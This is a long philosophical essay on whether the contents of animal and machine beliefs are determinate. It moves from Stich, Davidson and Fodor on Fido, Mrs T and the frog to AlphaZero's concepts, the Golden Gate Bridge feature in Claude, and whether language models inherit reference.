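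In *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* (1973), David Armstrong suggested that we speak loosely when we report what animals believe. He proposed that these reports are *transparent*, meaning that we may replace a name or description in them with another for the same thing. Suppose Todd believes that the Postmaster General is Irish, and the Postmaster General, unknown to Todd, is the man next door. On a transparent reading, it is true that Todd believes the man next door is Irish. On an *opaque* reading, we may not make this replacement, because the report also conveys how Todd thinks of the man. When we say that a dog believes his master is at the door, according to Armstrong, we mean that the dog has one idea that picks out the man we call his master, another that picks out the door, and a third that applies to roughly the same pairs of things as our word "at". The report doesn't give the belief's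 exact content, but Armstrong thought that there was one and that animal psychologists might discover it after generations of work. He therefore took the dog's belief to be a case of underdetermination.

Stich objected that English has no construction of the kind Armstrong needs, which would let us replace predicates as well as names. Suppose Jones believes that the head of department will audit his class. Suppose also that the only person who will in fact audit it is the only person to have witnessed the birth of a giant panda in captivity. It doesn't follow, on any reading, that Jones believes the head of department has witnessed the birth of a panda. Stich admitted that the problem is superficial, since Armstrong could introduce a new verb, "believes*", that permits both kinds of replacement.

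His more serious objection is that even if animal psychology told us exactly what Fido responds to, it would not produce the opaque report of his beliefs that Armstrong expects. Suppose years of research give us a complete list of the shapes, textures, colours and surface chemicals that set off Fido's bone-recognising behaviour, so that he shows it when and only when an object has those properties. Now a bone with those properties lies in front of him, and he tenses with anticipation. It is still wrong to say he believes there is a bone in front of him, for the same reasons as before. It is even worse to say he believes there is an object with those properties in front of him, since nobody could believe that without knowing a good deal of geometry and organic chemistry.

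This objection assumes that the content of a belief includes how the believer thinks of things. Someone who identifies content with the circumstances in which a belief would be true could reply that the list does give the content of Fido's belief, even though Fido could never understand the list. But then the psychologists would not have found what Armstrong hoped for, a way to state the belief as the dog has it.

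Stich concluded that the difficulty comes from how we state beliefs, not from our ignorance of dogs. We are comfortable ascribing a specific belief to a subject only when we can assume that the subject has a broad network of related beliefs much like ours. Stich rejected the inference that dogs therefore have no beliefs. It assumes that every belief must have a content we can state, which would also deny beliefs to a future scientist explaining to her students a theory quite unlike any of ours. She is surely expressing beliefs, though we have no sentences for them.

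Stich held that the question whether animals like Fido have beliefs has no answer. The states we normally call beliefs play a certain role in causing behaviour, and they have contents we can state. Fido's states play that role, but we can't state their contents, and our everyday concept of belief doesn't settle whether the role is enough. If we count his states as beliefs, Stich thought, we can't readily say when they are true, or whether Fido reasons well, since good reasoning largely consists in getting from truths to further truths. If we don't count them, then whether a state is a belief depends on how much its owner resembles us, and that distinction isn't useful to a science of behaviour. The indeterminacy Stich claimed concerns whether Fido's states are beliefs, not which of several contents they have.

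### Mrs T and the two buttons

Stich returned to the subject in *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983). In the chapter *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, he describes Mrs T, who had worked for his family when he was a child. President William McKinley's assassination in 1901 had shocked her deeply, and she often talked about it in her sixties. Then she gradually lost her memory. A few weeks before she died, she could still say that McKinley had been assassinated, but she did not know whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination was, or whether she herself had died.

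Stich supposes that Mrs T had lost only memories and could reason as well as ever. If someone had restored her other beliefs, the state that led her to say "McKinley was assassinated" would have interacted with them just as it used to. Yet almost everyone he asked said that she no longer believed McKinley was assassinated. What she believes seems to depend on what else she believes, even if the inner state has not changed.

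There was no particular moment at which Mrs T stopped believing that McKinley was assassinated. In the next chapter, *A Content Theory of Belief*, Stich argues that her belief gradually became less similar to ours, and that to ascribe a belief is to claim a similarity of this kind. When Anna says "Mrs T believes that McKinley was assassinated", she acts out an assertion that he was, and claims that Mrs T is in a state similar to the one that would normally lead Anna to make that assertion sincerely.

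Stich distinguishes three main kinds of similarity. Two beliefs are similar in *causal pattern* if they interact in similar ways with perception, other mental states and behaviour. He treats this kind as basic because the others presuppose it to some degree. Two beliefs are *ideologically* similar if the people who hold them have similar related beliefs, which Mrs T had lost. They are similar in *reference* if the words the two people would use to express them refer to the same things. Stich imagines Tom, a modern American who has heard a few facts about President Eisenhower under the name "Ike". He also imagines Dick, a Victorian who has heard matching facts about Reginald Angell-James, a public figure also known as "Ike". Each would say that Ike was some kind of politician who played golf a lot, and their related beliefs are similar. Most people still judge that Tom and Dick believe different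 things, because they are talking about different men.

Which kind of similarity matters depends on why we are asking. Suppose Mrs T sees her husband wired to a chair and screaming, apparently from electric shocks. An experimenter tells her that the red button will stop the shocks if McKinley was assassinated, and the green button will stop them if he was not. She rushes to press the red button. It is now hard to resist saying that she did so because she believed McKinley was assassinated, even though her memory is no better than it was during the conversation about his death. We want to explain a choice, so we attend to how her state affects what she does and ignore the related beliefs she has lost. A sceptic could say that she only matched the experimenter's words to a phrase she had retained. Even so, the example shows how easily our judgement of a subject can change when nothing about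 the subject has changed.

The same thing happens when we describe a dog's beliefs. Fido chases a squirrel down an alley, loses sight of it and barks at the foot of an oak tree. We naturally say he believes the squirrel is up the tree. That description no longer sounds quite correct once somebody asks whether he believes the squirrel is an animal, and whether he would have behaved any differently towards a squirrel-shaped machine that smelled right. Stich compares this to asking whether the Soviet Union was more like Canada or more like Cuba. The answer is Canada if the conversation is about climate and Cuba if it is about politics.

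In 1983 Stich therefore withdrew his earlier verdict. "Fido believes that the squirrel is up the tree" can be true in one conversation and false in another, without contradiction. This account is better than saying that the question has no answer, because it explains why people looking at the same dog disagreed. But Stich did not think it made belief a suitable concept for science, and he proposed that psychology should describe inner states by their form and leave out content.

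In *Reply to Egan*, Stich later summed up his account by saying that it makes ascriptions of content vague, sensitive to context and relative to the observer. An alien that ascribed beliefs to us in the same way would use its own beliefs as the standard, and it might have no sentence that states what we believe, just as we have none for Fido. That would give us no reason to conclude that our beliefs lack definite contents.

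### Truth or agreement

Davidson also held that we can't ascribe one belief without assuming many others, and he expressed this as a form of charity. A person needs many true beliefs about something before we can say that she has a false one about it. In a passage from "Thought and Talk" (1975) that Stich quotes, Davidson asked whether some ancient people really believed that the earth was flat. We identify the earth partly as one of several large, cool bodies that circle a very hot star. If these people believed none of this, they may not have been thinking about the earth at all.

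Stich agreed that we need a shared background of beliefs, but he thought those beliefs have to agree with ours, whether or not they are true, because a subject may lack most of our beliefs without having any false ones. Mrs T is close to being such a subject, since she has forgotten nearly everything about death and politics rather than formed false beliefs about them.

For most human subjects, the two versions of charity give much the same result, provided most of our own beliefs are true. The results differ for a subject that is usually right in terms foreign to us. Suppose the alien that navigates by magnetic fields almost always gets home. If charity requires truth, the alien easily meets the requirement, and we have good reason to think its beliefs are about something. It may not meet a requirement of agreement with us, since most of us have few beliefs about magnetic fields and none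 that rest on sensing them.

The version based on truth is less parochial, but an interpreter can't apply it without relying on her own view of what is true. To interpret the alien as correctly believing that the field slopes towards its nest, she must first find out which way the field slopes. A magnetometer and some knowledge of physics would help. As she learns more about the things the alien is right about, she also comes to agree with it more, so the two requirements converge again. They still explain an early failure differently, since on Davidson's version she may have failed because she knew too little about the alien's world, while on Stich's she failed because she did not yet share enough of its beliefs.

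Lewis's version of charity suits the alien better than either of the other two, because the interpreter attributes the beliefs that would be reasonable given the alien's history of evidence. She should therefore expect an alien with unusual senses to have unusual beliefs. But she first has to work out what the alien's senses give it evidence of.

### Does thought require language?

Davidson drew a stronger conclusion about dogs than Stich did. According to Pompe-Alama's *Crediting Animals with the Ability to Think*, he denied that animals have beliefs because he thought that propositional attitudes presuppose language. In "Rational Animals" (1982), he borrowed Norman Malcolm's example of a dog that chases a cat and barks up the wrong tree. Suppose the tree is an oak and also the oldest tree in sight. Does the dog believe that the cat went up the oak, or that it went up the oldest tree? A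 person could believe one without believing the other, but nothing in the dog's life seems to distinguish the two beliefs.

Davidson treated this as a reason for doubt and based his main argument on surprise. Suppose I believe I have a coin in my pocket, then empty the pocket and am surprised to find no coin. Davidson held that I can be surprised only if I notice that my belief was false, and that this requires me to have the concept of a belief, something that can be true or false regardless of what I think. He added that nobody can have beliefs without being capable of surprise, so nobody can have beliefs without the concept of belief. He thought we get this concept by communicating with other people about a shared world, since that is how we find out that our view of things can differ from how they are. He admitted that he did not know how to show that communication was the only way to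 get it.

The step from surprise to the concept of belief is the weakest in Davidson's argument. A dog that finds its bowl empty can look startled, sniff around and stop expecting food there. It has corrected its expectation without necessarily thinking about that expectation. Young children also appear to have beliefs about where the biscuits are before they can explain that someone else's belief about it is false. If Davidson insisted that a state counts as a belief only if the subject can reflect on it, his conclusion would be about a more sophisticated kind of state, and we could still ask whether the dog's simpler state has definite content.

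Beck (2019), in *Can we really know what animals are thinking?*, accepts that animals think but argues that there are principled limits on our ability to say what they think. A chimpanzee named Sarah learned a rudimentary language with great effort, but no animal has mastered the recursive syntax that a three-year-old child uses. Beck concludes that animals do not think in anything like human sentences. He compares stating their thoughts to describing the *Mona Lisa*, which we can do approximately but not exactly. Even a minutely detailed description would not be a translation, which recalls Stich's list of the properties that Fido responds to.

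Beck and Stich give different explanations of why we fail to state what an animal thinks. If Stich is right, sharing more of the animal's beliefs would help us state them. Beck's explanation implies that even someone with very similar beliefs might be unable to put the animal's thought into a sentence, just as a person who knows a face well may be unable to describe it. Nothing in this explanation suggests that the thought is indeterminate, since something can be definite and still be hard to put into words, as the *Mona Lisa* is.

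### Concepts that we cannot translate

Davidson also rejected the idea of a language that we could never translate. In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), he considered the claim that other beings might organise their experience through a wholly different system of concepts. He argued that if we can translate what they say, their system is not wholly different, and if we can't, we have no reason to think their noises are language. Applied to aliens, this argument would rule out definite beliefs that we could never state.

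*A Content Theory of Belief* presents a reply that other philosophers had made. We can imagine changing a person's beliefs one at a time until they are nothing like ours. Or we can imagine a line of people, with us at one end and somebody we can't understand at the other, in which each person's beliefs are much like the next person's. Neighbours understand each other, but the small losses in translation add up. The people at the far end may be our own descendants, with a better science than ours. It would be strange to say they have no language just because we can't translate them, when their neighbours can.

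Stich thought that our everyday psychology can lead us to doubt either that other people reason as we do or that we have stated their beliefs correctly. His example is a report by the anthropologist Evans-Pritchard that the Nuer people believe a cucumber used in certain sacrifices is an ox. At first we may suspect that the Nuer do not reason as we do. That suspicion fades as we learn more about their rituals and other beliefs. But it also becomes less clear that "is an ox" correctly states what they believe, since we had to imagine a very different network of beliefs to make sense of it. Anthropologists often deal with this by keeping the native word and explaining at length how people use it. This makes a belief intelligible without translating it, which is a possibility Davidson's dilemma overlooks.

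### Inexpressible or indeterminate?

None of these arguments shows that a content is indeterminate merely because we can't state it. A biologist who travelled back to Caesar's Rome would still believe that genes consist of DNA, although no Latin sentence of the time could state this. Her belief would be definite before the Romans could express it. Stich came close to accepting this. In 1979 he said that depriving beliefs of expressible content also deprives them of truth values. He later took the more plausible position, in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, that a future scientist's belief might have truth conditions that nobody can specify in present-day English.

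It also does not follow from the fact that ascriptions vary with context. A girl may count as tall in her primary school and short on a basketball court, but her height is the same in both places. Likewise, Mrs T's state did not change when we started thinking about buttons instead of biographies.

Stich would say that the comparison with height assumes too much. We can measure height independently of how we use the word "tall", but he thought there was no such independent thing as "the content" of Mrs T's belief. In everyday psychology we describe beliefs with sentences, and he held that asking for the content itself makes no sense until somebody defines "content". If he is right, there is no further content that we are unable to express. But this conclusion needs an argument that no good definition is available, and our lack of a suitable sentence for Fido's belief does not show that.

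Fido, however, is a case where rival contents seem to fit equally well. *A Content Theory of Belief* introduces the word "furrel" for anything that Fido treats the same way as a squirrel, including suitable machines. Suppose he chases a mechanical squirrel up the oak. We could interpret him as falsely believing that a squirrel is up there, or as truly believing that a furrel is. These interpretations conflict, but more observation of what he chases will not decide between them, because both fit all of it. Perhaps some other fact would, such as how he or his ancestors came to respond to squirrels. If not, it is indeterminate which belief he has.

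The squirrel problem is easier to solve for people. Someone who learns that the thing in the tree is a machine will say "Oh, I thought it was a squirrel", which is good evidence that she was thinking about squirrels and not furrels. She associates the word "squirrel" with being alive, giving birth and having a skeleton, and she stops applying it to things that lack these features. Fido makes fewer associations of this kind, so fewer facts about him count against either interpretation.

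This suggests that being unlike us causes two separate problems. We may be unable to state a subject's beliefs if its concepts are foreign to us, and the beliefs may be indeterminate if they have few connections with one another. The future scientist has foreign concepts but a rich network of beliefs, so her beliefs could be as determinate as ours. Strangeness alone is therefore not a good reason to expect indeterminacy. Mrs T used only familiar words, but by the end little made it true that she meant assassination by "assassinated". Fido has both problems. However, a creature with few beliefs need not have indeterminate ones, since a single simple response might have a very clear cause or purpose.

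In "AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics" (2024), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever define alien content as content that humans do not or cannot express, and consider it plausible that sophisticated AI systems have some. Stich begins with the ascriber and measures how similar the subject is to her, whereas Cappelen and Dever begin with whatever gives the system's states their contents. This may include the system's causal history and its relations to its surroundings, and they warn against assuming that it works exactly as it does in humans. On their approach, our inability to find an English sentence for a state's content is a fact about English and does not settle what the system represents. They therefore need a theory of what gives a machine's states their contents, and the case for alien content is only as strong as that theory.

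Chalmers suggests that we could develop new notation for an AI system's attitudes where ordinary language fails to express them. This is a sensible response to inexpressibility, since scientists and musicians have often done the same. But a sentence like "the system judges that this position is K" is not useful until somebody can explain K or teach people to recognise it. New notation also would not remove indeterminacy, because we would still need to know whether "K" stands for something like squirrels or something like furrels.

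### Teaching people a machine's concepts

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested whether people can learn a machine's unfamiliar concepts. They studied AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search procedure and reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without studying human games. They looked in the network's activations for concepts that human players seemed not to have, then tried to teach these concepts to four grandmasters.

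They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for a task, and assumed that each one corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. To find such directions, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose in a position with lines that it considered and rejected. Let z be the list of activations at some step of the chosen line, and z′ the list at the same step of a rejected line. They searched for a list of numbers v such that

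v · z ≥ v · z′

at every step, where v · z means multiplying each activation by the corresponding number in v and adding up the results. Among the lists that satisfied this condition, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to set many entries to zero. The idea is that AlphaZero prefers the chosen line because it contains more of whatever v measures. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

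Schut and colleagues had some evidence that there was something new to find. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. At one late layer, the activations varied along 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. The positions themselves varied along almost equal numbers of directions, 728 and 730, so greater variety on the board did not explain the difference.

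To find advanced ideas, they looked only at positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, of different strengths, disagreed about the best move. They then tested whether they could teach each candidate concept to an earlier version that rarely chose the right moves in positions illustrating it. This test ruled out 97.6% of the candidates. They dropped 27.1% of the rest because directions taken from AlphaZero's games did not reproduce those concepts better than directions taken from human games.

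Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles illustrating each of three or four surviving concepts. The grandmasters then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
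|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the four players solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before the teaching and 24 of 51 (47%) after it. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. But if we treat the concepts as independent, the counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the result is less precise than reported. All four players received the teaching, so we can't compare them with players who only had more practice. The researchers also acknowledge that the examples may have prompted the players to look for counterintuitive moves in general.

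One concept shows how hard these ideas are to put into words. In one of its four puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward to provoke a pawn advance, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king, so in one line White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles before being taught the concept and two afterwards. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive purposes, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. Many ordinary human plans fit that description, and the researchers acknowledge that it may not fully capture the concept.

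Other concepts did not transfer. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) discuss one in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the study. It involves playing for space instead of winning back lost material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle based on this concept before being taught it, but missed the move in another puzzle afterwards. The researchers suggest that human players give more weight to keeping the king safe, and that the concept may be difficult to learn or need more examples.

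If the gains are real, we can learn to use some contents that we can't yet state. The grandmasters learned from examples, much as a child learns "squirrel" or an anthropologist learns a native word by living among the people who use it. This fits Stich's view that a shared background matters, because the players and the program follow the same rules and both play to win. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* also found that many human chess concepts can be recovered from the program's activations. An alien whose senses and purposes we did not share would be much harder to learn from.

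The experiment is less helpful on indeterminacy. Schut and colleagues admit that it is not immediately clear what the examples of a concept have in common, or what makes them a single concept for AlphaZero. The list v sorts lines of play, but several ideas could sort those lines in the same way. A grandmaster who finds AlphaZero's move in two new puzzles may have grasped the same idea, or a different one that leads to the same moves, just as "plus" and "quus" give the same answers for small numbers.

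## Do causes, functions or consciousness fix content?

On Stich's view, the content of Fido's beliefs depends partly on who describes them. Many philosophers think it depends only on facts about Fido, such as what causes his inner states, what those states do, or what they evolved to do. They have tried to turn this idea into a *psychosemantic theory*, a theory of what gives inner states their contents. Such a theory should explain, for example, why certain neurons in the visual system represent edges. One answer that Chalmers mentions is that edges cause those neurons to fire.

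A theory like this should apply to subjects unlike us. An alien's inner states have causes and effects whether or not we share its concepts, so it could have definite beliefs before anyone tried to interpret it. But it would have them only if those causes and effects favoured one content over its rivals.

### Information and use

According to Chalmers, most psychosemantic theories rely on an information condition, a use condition or both. Under the information condition, a state represents what it carries information about, which is roughly what it correlates with under suitable conditions. Smoke, for example, carries information about fire. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske held that a state carries the information that p only if, given the state and certain background conditions, the probability of p is 1. Goldstein and Levinstein note in *Does ChatGPT Have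 a Mind?* that other philosophers require only that the state make p more probable.

On the use condition, what a state represents depends on what it causes. Roughly, a state represents food if it drives behaviour directed at food, such as approaching it and chewing. Desire is the clearest case, since a subject desires something when it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true.

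Information works well for perception but badly for abstract thoughts, since it is hard to see what a thought about democracy would reliably correlate with. Use works better for abstract thoughts, but Chalmers notes that it often leaves contents indeterminate. Anna's choices, for instance, fitted two different combinations of belief and desire. Philosophers therefore increasingly appeal to both information and use.

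The alien that navigates by magnetic fields has an inner state that correlates with the direction in which the field slopes and makes the alien turn that way. An interpreter could discover this with a magnetometer, without sharing any of the alien's beliefs. But the field slopes towards the alien's nest, so the state also correlates with the direction of the nest, and turning that way takes the alien home. Both "the field slopes that way" and "the nest is that way" therefore meet both conditions.

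### The disjunction problem

A man sees a cow on a dark night and takes it for a horse. The mental state he is in usually occurs when he sees a horse, but it also occurs when he sees a cow in the dark, so it correlates better with "horse or cow in the dark" than with "horse". If a state represents whatever it correlates with best, the man has made no mistake, because he correctly believes that there is a horse or a cow in the dark in front of him. Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*. Anything that causes a state seems to become part of its content, so no state could be false. The squirrel and the furrel raised the same problem for Fido, but here it arises for a human with an ordinary concept.

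Dretske appealed to how the man learned the concept. As a child he learned it in good light from somebody who corrected his mistakes, so at that time the state occurred only when there was a horse. Dretske held that the state's content is what it carried information about during this learning period, and that the state can be false afterwards. Fodor objected that the child would have made the same mistake if his teacher had shown him a cow in the dark, so even during the learning period either a horse or a cow in the dark would have produced the state. It is also difficult to say when a person stops learning a concept.

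Fodor's own solution, in *Psychosemantics* (1987), was *asymmetric dependence*. Zebras and painted mules both cause a visitor to a zoo to think "zebra", but the mules do so only because zebras do. If zebras stopped having this effect, painted mules would stop too, whereas she could learn to recognise the mules by their ears and still think "zebra" when she saw a zebra. The thought is about zebras because its connection with mules depends on its connection with zebras, and not the other way round.

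On this view, if we could train Fido to ignore mechanical squirrels while he still chased real ones, but could not do the reverse, his state would be about squirrels. But training might change what the state is about. A dog that starts out thinking about furrels could end up thinking about squirrels, and it would pass the same test.

Fodor also has to explain why the thought is about zebras and not about the striped, horse-like appearance that both animals share. Zebras make the visitor think "zebra" only because they have that appearance, so the connection between zebras and the thought seems to depend on the connection between the appearance and the thought. Fodor replied that no single appearance is essential, since a sound, a footprint or a sign on a fence could also make her think "zebra", and their common feature is their connection with zebras. This is a good reply for a person who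 can recognise zebras in many ways, but it doesn't help with an animal that has only one way of detecting something.

### What is the frog's state for?

A frog has visual cells that fire when a small dark object moves across its view, and the frog then snaps at the object. In a pond, most such objects are flies or other edible insects. In a laboratory, the frog will also snap at a pellet moved past it. The frog's state could represent any of at least three things, and when the frog is wrong depends on which of them it represents.

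| What the frog snaps at | "A fly is there" | "A small dark moving thing is there" | "Food is there" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | true | true | true |
| An edible beetle | false | true | true |
| A lead pellet | false | true | false |

Function-based theories are attempts to choose between them by identifying what the state is for. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump blood, because that is why natural selection favoured animals with hearts. Something with a function can fail to perform it, so these theories allow for error. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains that the frog's evolutionary history entitles us to say that a frog misrepresents a speck of dirt as a fly.

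Fodor doubted that this history could determine which candidate is the right one. Where frogs evolved, snapping at small dark moving things was a way of catching flies, and frogs that did it left more offspring. Whether we describe their target as flies or as small dark moving things, the number of flies they caught is the same.

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander answered him differently. Millikan looks at the systems that use the state, such as those that control the frog's tongue and digestion. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when the object was food, so on her theory the state represents food and the frog is wrong about the pellet. Neander looks at the system that produces the state. On her account of toads, as Goldstein and Levinstein describe it, the state has the function of responding to small, dark, moving objects and therefore represents those. On her theory, a frog that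 snaps at a pellet has made no perceptual mistake, which fits the fact that there is nothing wrong with its eyes.

Each theory gives a definite answer, and the theories can agree on every fact in the frog's history. The content is therefore indeterminate only if nothing makes one theory correct. Biologists may just want to explain two things, how the frog's eye works and why snapping keeps it alive, and find a different description useful for each. A person can notice a small dark thing and judge that it isn't food, so she has two states where the frog has one. This supports the suggestion that content is less determinate when a subject's states have few connections with one another.

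The same applies to the alien. Neander's approach suggests that its state is about the field, while Millikan's suggests that it is about the nest. But if the alien also remembers the landmarks around its nest, and starts searching when the field has led it to the wrong valley, then it has one state that follows the field and another that it checks against the nest. This gives us reason to distinguish the two contents, even though we can't sense magnetic fields.

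Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, produces an exact physical copy of him, which walks to his house and seems to greet his friends. Nothing selected the copy's inner states for anything, so function-based theories imply that they have no content, at least at first. Some philosophers think this refutes the theories. Millikan accepts the consequence because she thinks our judgements about such an unlikely case are a poor guide to what representation is in real creatures.

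### Is it about the bridge?

In 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported finding a direction in the activations of its language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When they greatly amplified the direction, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations and described itself as the bridge. Suppose such a direction also responds, more weakly, to some other bridges. It might be about the Golden Gate Bridge, bridges in general, text that mentions a bridge, or the words likely to come next.

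Even if the direction is about the bridge, it is not a belief on its own, because it does not represent the bridge as being long, orange or closed for repairs. Chalmers distinguishes finding a system's concepts from finding its propositional attitudes. A system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

The weak response to other bridges raises the disjunction problem again. The response could be a mistake, or it could show that the direction is about bridges in general. It could also be an association, as when a person reading about the Brooklyn Bridge is reminded of the Golden Gate Bridge without confusing the two. Researchers could apply Fodor's test by retraining the model to stop responding to one bridge and checking whether it still responded to the other. But as with Fido, retraining might have given the direction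 a new content.

The model's state might represent text rather than the bridge, because text affects the model most directly. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a causal connection can be indirect. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that text causes activations in the model. They add that a state need not be an effect of what it represents. A fall in air pressure causes both a barometer's reading and the storm that follows, so the reading carries information about the storm although neither causes the other.

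These replies show how the direction could be about the bridge, but not why it is about the bridge rather than the text in between. The variety of things that trigger it is a better reason to think it is about the bridge. An English name for the bridge, a Chinese name for it and a photograph of it have no letters in common, which is evidence against the direction being about a particular string of letters. It is weaker evidence against the direction being about "something that mentions or depicts the Golden Gate Bridge", because that description fits the same cases.

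A network may also track something we have no word for. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine engineers training a network to detect stop signs by showing it two piles of photographs. The network must have picked up some property, which they call S, that most photographs in one pile have and most in the other lack. S need not be the property of showing a stop sign. Small changes that a person would hardly notice, such as a few bits of coloured tape, can make image recognition systems respond wrongly, so a photograph can show a stop sign but lack S. But whether a missed sign is a *mistake* depends on whether the network represents stop signs or S.

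The use condition also doesn't settle whether the direction represents the bridge or represents that words about the bridge are likely to follow. Amplifying the direction makes the model write about the bridge, which we should expect in either case. A system that could do more than write would provide better evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein mention Google's PaLM-E, which connects a language model to a robot arm that can fetch a bag of crisps. If amplifying a direction made a robot set off for a bridge, the hypothesis that the direction represents likely words would explain the robot's behaviour badly.

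Goldstein and Levinstein consider another condition, that the relations between a system's states must mirror the relations between the things they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. They cite experiments in which Patel and Pavlick gave the text-only model GPT-3 simple grids of numbers with a single 1 in them. Given labelled examples of only some directions, such as north and east, the model could label the others correctly. Given examples that matched shades of red to numerical colour codes, it could also match shades of blue. This is good evidence that the model's states for directions and colours stand in the right relations to one another. But the model also learned to label grids that the experimenters had rotated. The same pattern of relations can fit more than one set of things, and Goldstein and Levinstein accept that structure alone may not determine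 what a state refers to.

They conclude that language models probably represent the world, because the models meet conditions from every theory they consider, including the requirement that a system's internal states affect what it does. They leave open which things in the world the models represent. These conclusions are compatible, because a state can meet every condition for having some content even if several different contents fit those conditions equally well.

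### What training selects for

A function-based theory could favour the bridge or the words, depending on what training selects for. In pre-training, the main stage of training, engineers give the model the beginning of a text, have it assign probabilities to what comes next, and adjust its weights so that the actual continuation becomes more probable. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that this is selection in the relevant sense. Weights that reduce the error tend to stay, much as traits that help animals reproduce tend to persist. Unlike genetic mutations, the adjustments aren't random, but Goldstein and Levinstein think this makes no difference, because both processes give us a standard for doing well or badly.

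Grindrod agrees with an earlier paper by Patrick Butlin that predicting words gives a model no function that involves the world. He imagines training a model on a sophisticated artificial language whose words refer to nothing. It would plausibly become just as good at predicting the next word as a model trained on a real language. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world can be a means of predicting text. A model predicting the next words of a physics textbook would benefit from some grasp of physics, so training could select for states that track the world because they help the model predict words.

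Grindrod's example shows that a network can predict text without representing anything outside the text, but not that networks do so when the text is about real things. Writers mention the Golden Gate Bridge's orange colour largely because the bridge is orange. A state that helps a network predict "orange" may therefore be useful because of the bridge's actual colour.

What people write can also differ from the facts, and then pre-training rewards predicting what they write. Suppose most writers wrongly said the Golden Gate Bridge was the longest bridge in the world. A model would make fewer errors by predicting "longest" than by predicting the truth. It may represent that the bridge is the longest in the world, or that people write that it is, and pre-training rewards both equally. The prediction doesn't show that the model's state is about text, because a child who read the same books would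 also have a false belief about the bridge.

After pre-training, engineers usually *fine-tune* a model, which means training it further for a particular purpose. For example, people might rate a chatbot's answers for truth, and the engineers then adjust the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière suggested that this could give the model a function that involves the world. Grindrod objects that pre-training produces most of what impresses us about these models, so it would be odd if something as marginal as fine-tuning determined whether they have content.

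He is right about where the abilities come from, but a small change can give something a new function. If someone wires a thermometer to a boiler, the thermometer gains the function of controlling the temperature, although nearly all the engineering went into measuring it. The raters are a bigger problem, because they can only reward what they believe. If they also think that the Golden Gate Bridge is the longest, fine-tuning will reward that answer too. Training on tasks with an independent check, such as whether a computer program runs, is less open to this objection.

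Fine-tuning therefore seems less relevant to whether the direction is about the bridge than to whether the model has anything like beliefs about the bridge. Fine-tuning can reward a model for giving true answers when the most common answers are false, which helps to distinguish "the bridge is the longest" from "people write that the bridge is the longest".

### Inheriting reference from human speakers

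In the 1970s, Kripke and Putnam argued that what our words refer to depends partly on facts outside our heads, a view called *externalism*. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen have applied it to language models, and *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattangadi and Schoubye 2025) discusses an example adapted from theirs. Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats this to her teacher. In fact, Gödel proved it. Lucy had never heard of Peano before, and her only belief about him is false. She has still said something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, because she acquired the name from people who used it for Peano.

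Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model could refer to Peano in the same way. Critics object that a model has access only to the forms of words, which do not determine what the words refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that these forms come with histories of meaningful use, which do determine what the words refer to.

Grindrod develops a similar idea from the work of Gareth Evans. The people who met Aristotle were *producers* in the practice of using his name, since they could add information about him from direct contact. We are only *consumers*, but we still refer to him. Grindrod suggests that language models are consumers of every name they use. On this view the sceptics are partly right, because models depend on people to maintain the connection between words and the world.

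Words can inherit reference very easily. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald point out that if a page about Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier and is accidentally copied, the name on the copy still refers to him. They argue that new sentences can inherit meaning too. A simple program might replace the name in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" with another name from its data and print "Plato was born in 1564". The new sentence is false, but it is meaningful because its words and grammatical structure come from meaningful human text. Lederman and Mahowald think newly invented names are harder to explain, since nobody has used them before to refer to the thing they name.

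Hattangadi and Schoubye deny that a model can inherit reference. Kripke held that somebody who takes over a name must intend to use it as others did. A person who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor. Hattangadi and Schoubye argue that intentions also settle which meaning of an ambiguous word a speaker has in mind. When Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", she may mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They say that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers either way, so nothing in the model could settle which meaning the word has.

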